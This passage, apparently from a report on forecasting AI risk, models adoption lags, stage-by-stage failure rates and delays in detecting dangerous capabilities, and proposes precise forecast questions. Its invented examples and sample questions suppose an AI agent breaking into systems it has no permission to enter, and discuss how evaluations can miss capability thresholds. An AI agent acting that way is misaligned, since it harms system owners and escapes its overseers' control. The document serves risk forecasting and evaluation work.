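| 2033 | 2035 (9%) | 2041 (12%) | 2053 (9%) |

Demonstration by 2035 is certain. Routine use by 2035 happens in four of the nine combinations, and their chances add up to 42%.

Suppose the AI system brings a 10% risk of some disaster. If the risk comes with demonstration, the chance of disaster by 2035 is 10%. If it comes only with routine use, the chance is 10% of 42%, or 4.2%. A forecaster who gives one date for the "arrival" of such AI hides this difference, and two readers could infer risks from the same forecast that differ by more than a factor of two.

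A single best guess can also mislead. Adding the middle values, 2029 and 8 years, gives 2037, which could suggest that routine use by 2035 is unlikely, even though its chance is 42%. But the example is rather coarse. Half of that 42% falls in 2035 itself, so moving the deadline to 2034 would cut the chance to 21%. A real forecast should use many more values of D and L.

A forecast should also allow for the chance that a technology never spreads. If there is a 20% chance that fewer than 10% of firms ever let AI keep their accounts, the probability of routine use by 2035 falls from 42% to about 34%, and the risk that depends on routine use falls to about 3.4%. The risk that comes with demonstration stays at 10%.

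### When the lag depends on the demonstration date

D and L may well be related. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the argument that very capable AI could remove obstacles to its own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. If fast progress brings the demonstration forward and also produces AI that is good at removing these obstacles, an early D will tend to come with a short L. The review also presents the opposing view that regulation, liability and organisational change will delay adoption however capable AI becomes. Organised opposition could add to these delays.

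Fast progress can also give firms a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding when to adopt AI, and finds that progress makes AI more valuable but doesn't necessarily make it worthwhile to build today's version into the business. A firm that redesigns its accounts department around one model may have to redesign it again a year later. It may do better to run small pilots in which staff learn skills they can use with later models. In that case an early D could come with a long L, and surveys would show many pilots but little deep use.

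The table shows the two extremes for the invented example, with the chances of each separate D and L unchanged.

| Relation between D and L | Routine use by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Disaster by 2035, if it needs routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 42% | 58% | 4.2% |
| The earlier the demonstration, the shorter the lag | 30% | 30% | 70% | 3% |
| The earlier the demonstration, the longer the lag | 0% | 30% | 70% | 3% |

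Both extremes give a 30% probability by 2035, but they are very different for a government that has to prepare. All of that probability falls in 2029 if lags are short after early demonstrations, and in 2035 if lags are long.

Other relations between D and L could push the chance of routine use by 2035 above 42%. A two-year lag leads to routine use by then whatever the demonstration date, and accounts for 30 percentage points. The rest comes from a 2027 demonstration followed by an eight-year lag, which has a 12% chance if D and L are independent but could have any chance from zero to 30%. The total can therefore lie between 30% and 60%, and the risk that depends on routine use between 3% and 6%, based only on how D and L are related.

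Past technologies provide some evidence of how the lag depends on the date of demonstration. Fink and colleagues found that in advanced economies, adoption lags were about 0.7% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. On that trend, a technology demonstrated in 2033 instead of 2027 would have a lag only 4% shorter, or 7.7 years instead of 8. For technologies invented after 1990, the decline was about 7% a year, which would reduce 8 years to about 5.3. But that estimate rests on 12 observations of mobile networks, so it is weak evidence about AI. The long-run trend is too small to matter much over six years, so the case for a strong relation has to rest on something particular to AI.

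### Four stages with different failure rates

Between demonstration and routine use, an AI system usually passes through testing, internal use and limited release before mass use. Each stage has its own exposure, E, and its own failure rate, r, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures in that stage, and adding up the stages gives:

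chance of a failure by time t = 1 - exp(-(r₁E₁ + r₂E₂ + r₃E₃ + r₄E₄))

Each E is the exposure built up in that stage by time t. With one stage and a small failure rate, this is almost the same as the rare-failure formula. The exposures depend on D and R, since testing starts around D and most of the exposure from mass use comes around R or later.

Here is another invented example, for an agent that might break into a system it has no permission to enter.

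| Stage | Tasks by time t | Failures per million tasks | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 50,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Internal use | 2 million | 0.2 | 0.4 | 39% |
| Limited release | 5 million | 0.02 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Mass use | 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 | 80% |

Mass use accounts for more than 99% of the tasks, yet there is a 39% chance of a break-in before any outsider can use the agent. A forecaster who applied the mass-use rate to every stage would estimate only a 0.2% chance of a break-in during the first two stages. Applying the testing rate to mass use would be just as misleading, because it would predict 2,000 break-ins there instead of one.

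Failure rates change between stages because the conditions change. Testers may remove safeguards, researchers inside a company may let an agent run for days, and customers usually face more restrictions but make a much wider variety of requests. OpenAI saw a more than 100-fold drop when it reran its cybersecurity test under customers' conditions. The model may also change before release.

A rate can change quickly even within one stage. According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 291 collisions in California in the second quarter of 2026 and 201 in the third, although its cars drove 18% further. Remote staff had to help stopped cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters. A forecaster who scaled the second-quarter figures by mileage would have predicted the calls for help well but expected about 343 collisions, 70% too many.

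The formula also assumes that the rates are known and that failures are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that training left the agent with no tendency to break in, and a 50% chance that it left a tendency that doubles every rate in the table. The expected number of failures is still 1.6, but the chance of at least one is 48% instead of 80%, because half the time nothing goes wrong. The forecast should also be updated as results come in, because each month without a break-in makes it slightly more likely that the agent has no such tendency, provided that somebody would have noticed a break-in.

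### When a failure happens and when somebody detects it

Failures can go undetected for months. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to recognise the January intrusion. If failures happened evenly over a three-year forecast and each took seven months to find, about a fifth would still be unknown when the forecast ended.

Demonstration dates have the same problem, because an AI system may pass a dangerous level of ability before any test shows it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and suppose that evaluators want to know when AI passes a threshold of 5. If tests detect the crossing at a constant rate k per unit of danger, the chance that evaluators have still missed it when AI is x units past the threshold is exp(-kx).

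With a k of 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing all the way to level 10 is about 8%. If the evaluators lack the money for harder tests and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to exp(-(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. Yet the average delay among detected crossings falls from 1.5 to 1.27 time steps, because the tests miss more of the crossings they would have detected late. An evaluator who looked only at past detections could therefore think the worse tests were faster.

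In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated a similar problem using METR's data on time horizons. The simulated models improve every three months from 2025 to 2030, and their time horizons double every seven months. The evaluators want to know when the horizon passes 291 hours, or about 12 days of continuous human work. A full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. Doubling a task's length roughly doubles the cost of running it, so evaluators short of money drop the longest tasks.

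Bova compared two ways of reading the results. The usual way adds up success rates and gives more weight to harder tasks. Without the hardest tasks, the total can stay below the warning level even after the model has passed the threshold, so evaluators on a tight budget detected the crossing late or never. METR's logistic method had no such lag, even on small budgets. The comparison probably favors METR's method, because the simulated models' success followed the same kind of curve that the method assumes. The result is still a good reason to record how long each task takes a person instead of reporting only a total score.

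Delays also matter more now than in Bova's simulation. In six months, a horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, the horizon of public models would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to Bova's threshold in about a year.

Bova and colleagues attribute delay not only to cheap tests but also to motivated reasoning, in which people under a tight deadline dismiss the first warnings as false alarms. Spending more on tests would do little about that. A forecast should therefore allow time for people to accept a warning as well as for a test to produce one.

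### Sample forecast questions

A confident answer to a vague question can be of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when AI will reach "human-machine intelligence parity". The question defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of this by 2040, but an exam score doesn't show whether AI could do a physicist's job.

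Even a forecast question about release needs a clear definition of release. On 2 September, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities. Waymo opened San Diego and Tampa to everybody six weeks later. Whether Waymo "served 14 cities by the end of September" depends on whether a city with a waiting list counts.

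The questions below therefore name the task, the reliability, the supervision, the share of users and the source that settles the answer.

| Date and deadline | Task and reliability | Supervision | Share of users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by the end of 2028 | An AI model completes 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours | No human help during the task | None needed; one model is enough | METR's published time horizons |
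| Internal use by the end of 2028 | AI agents carry out half of a developer's research tasks, and staff reject fewer than 10% of the results | Staff check finished results but not each step | One leading AI developer | The developer's risk report, confirmed by an outside evaluator |
| Release by the end of 2027 | Waymo offers driverless rides in 30 American cities and reports fewer than 10 collisions per million miles in California that quarter | Nobody at the wheel; remote staff may help | Any adult, with no waiting list | Waymo's list of open cities and the California regulator's data |
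| Routine use by the end of 2030 | AI agents complete day-long programming tasks, and at least 90% of the results need no later repair | Nobody reads the code before it goes into use | 10% of American professional programmers, every week | A random-sample survey that nobody yet runs |

The question about programmers can't be settled today, so someone would need to start the survey well before 2030. The internal-use question may also be hard to settle, because a company may not publish the figures. The forecaster should say in advance whether missing evidence counts as a "no" or cancels the question.

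A question about harm needs two deadlines, one for the harm and one for the report of it. One could ask whether an AI agent will break into another organisation's computers during 2028 without a person telling it to, according to a report that the developer, the victim or METR publishes by the end of 2029. The extra year leaves time for a discovery as slow as Anthropic's. Forecasters can also make the question conditional by asking how likely such a break-in is within a year of the 160-hour demonstration, and how likely within a year of routine use by 10% of programmers.
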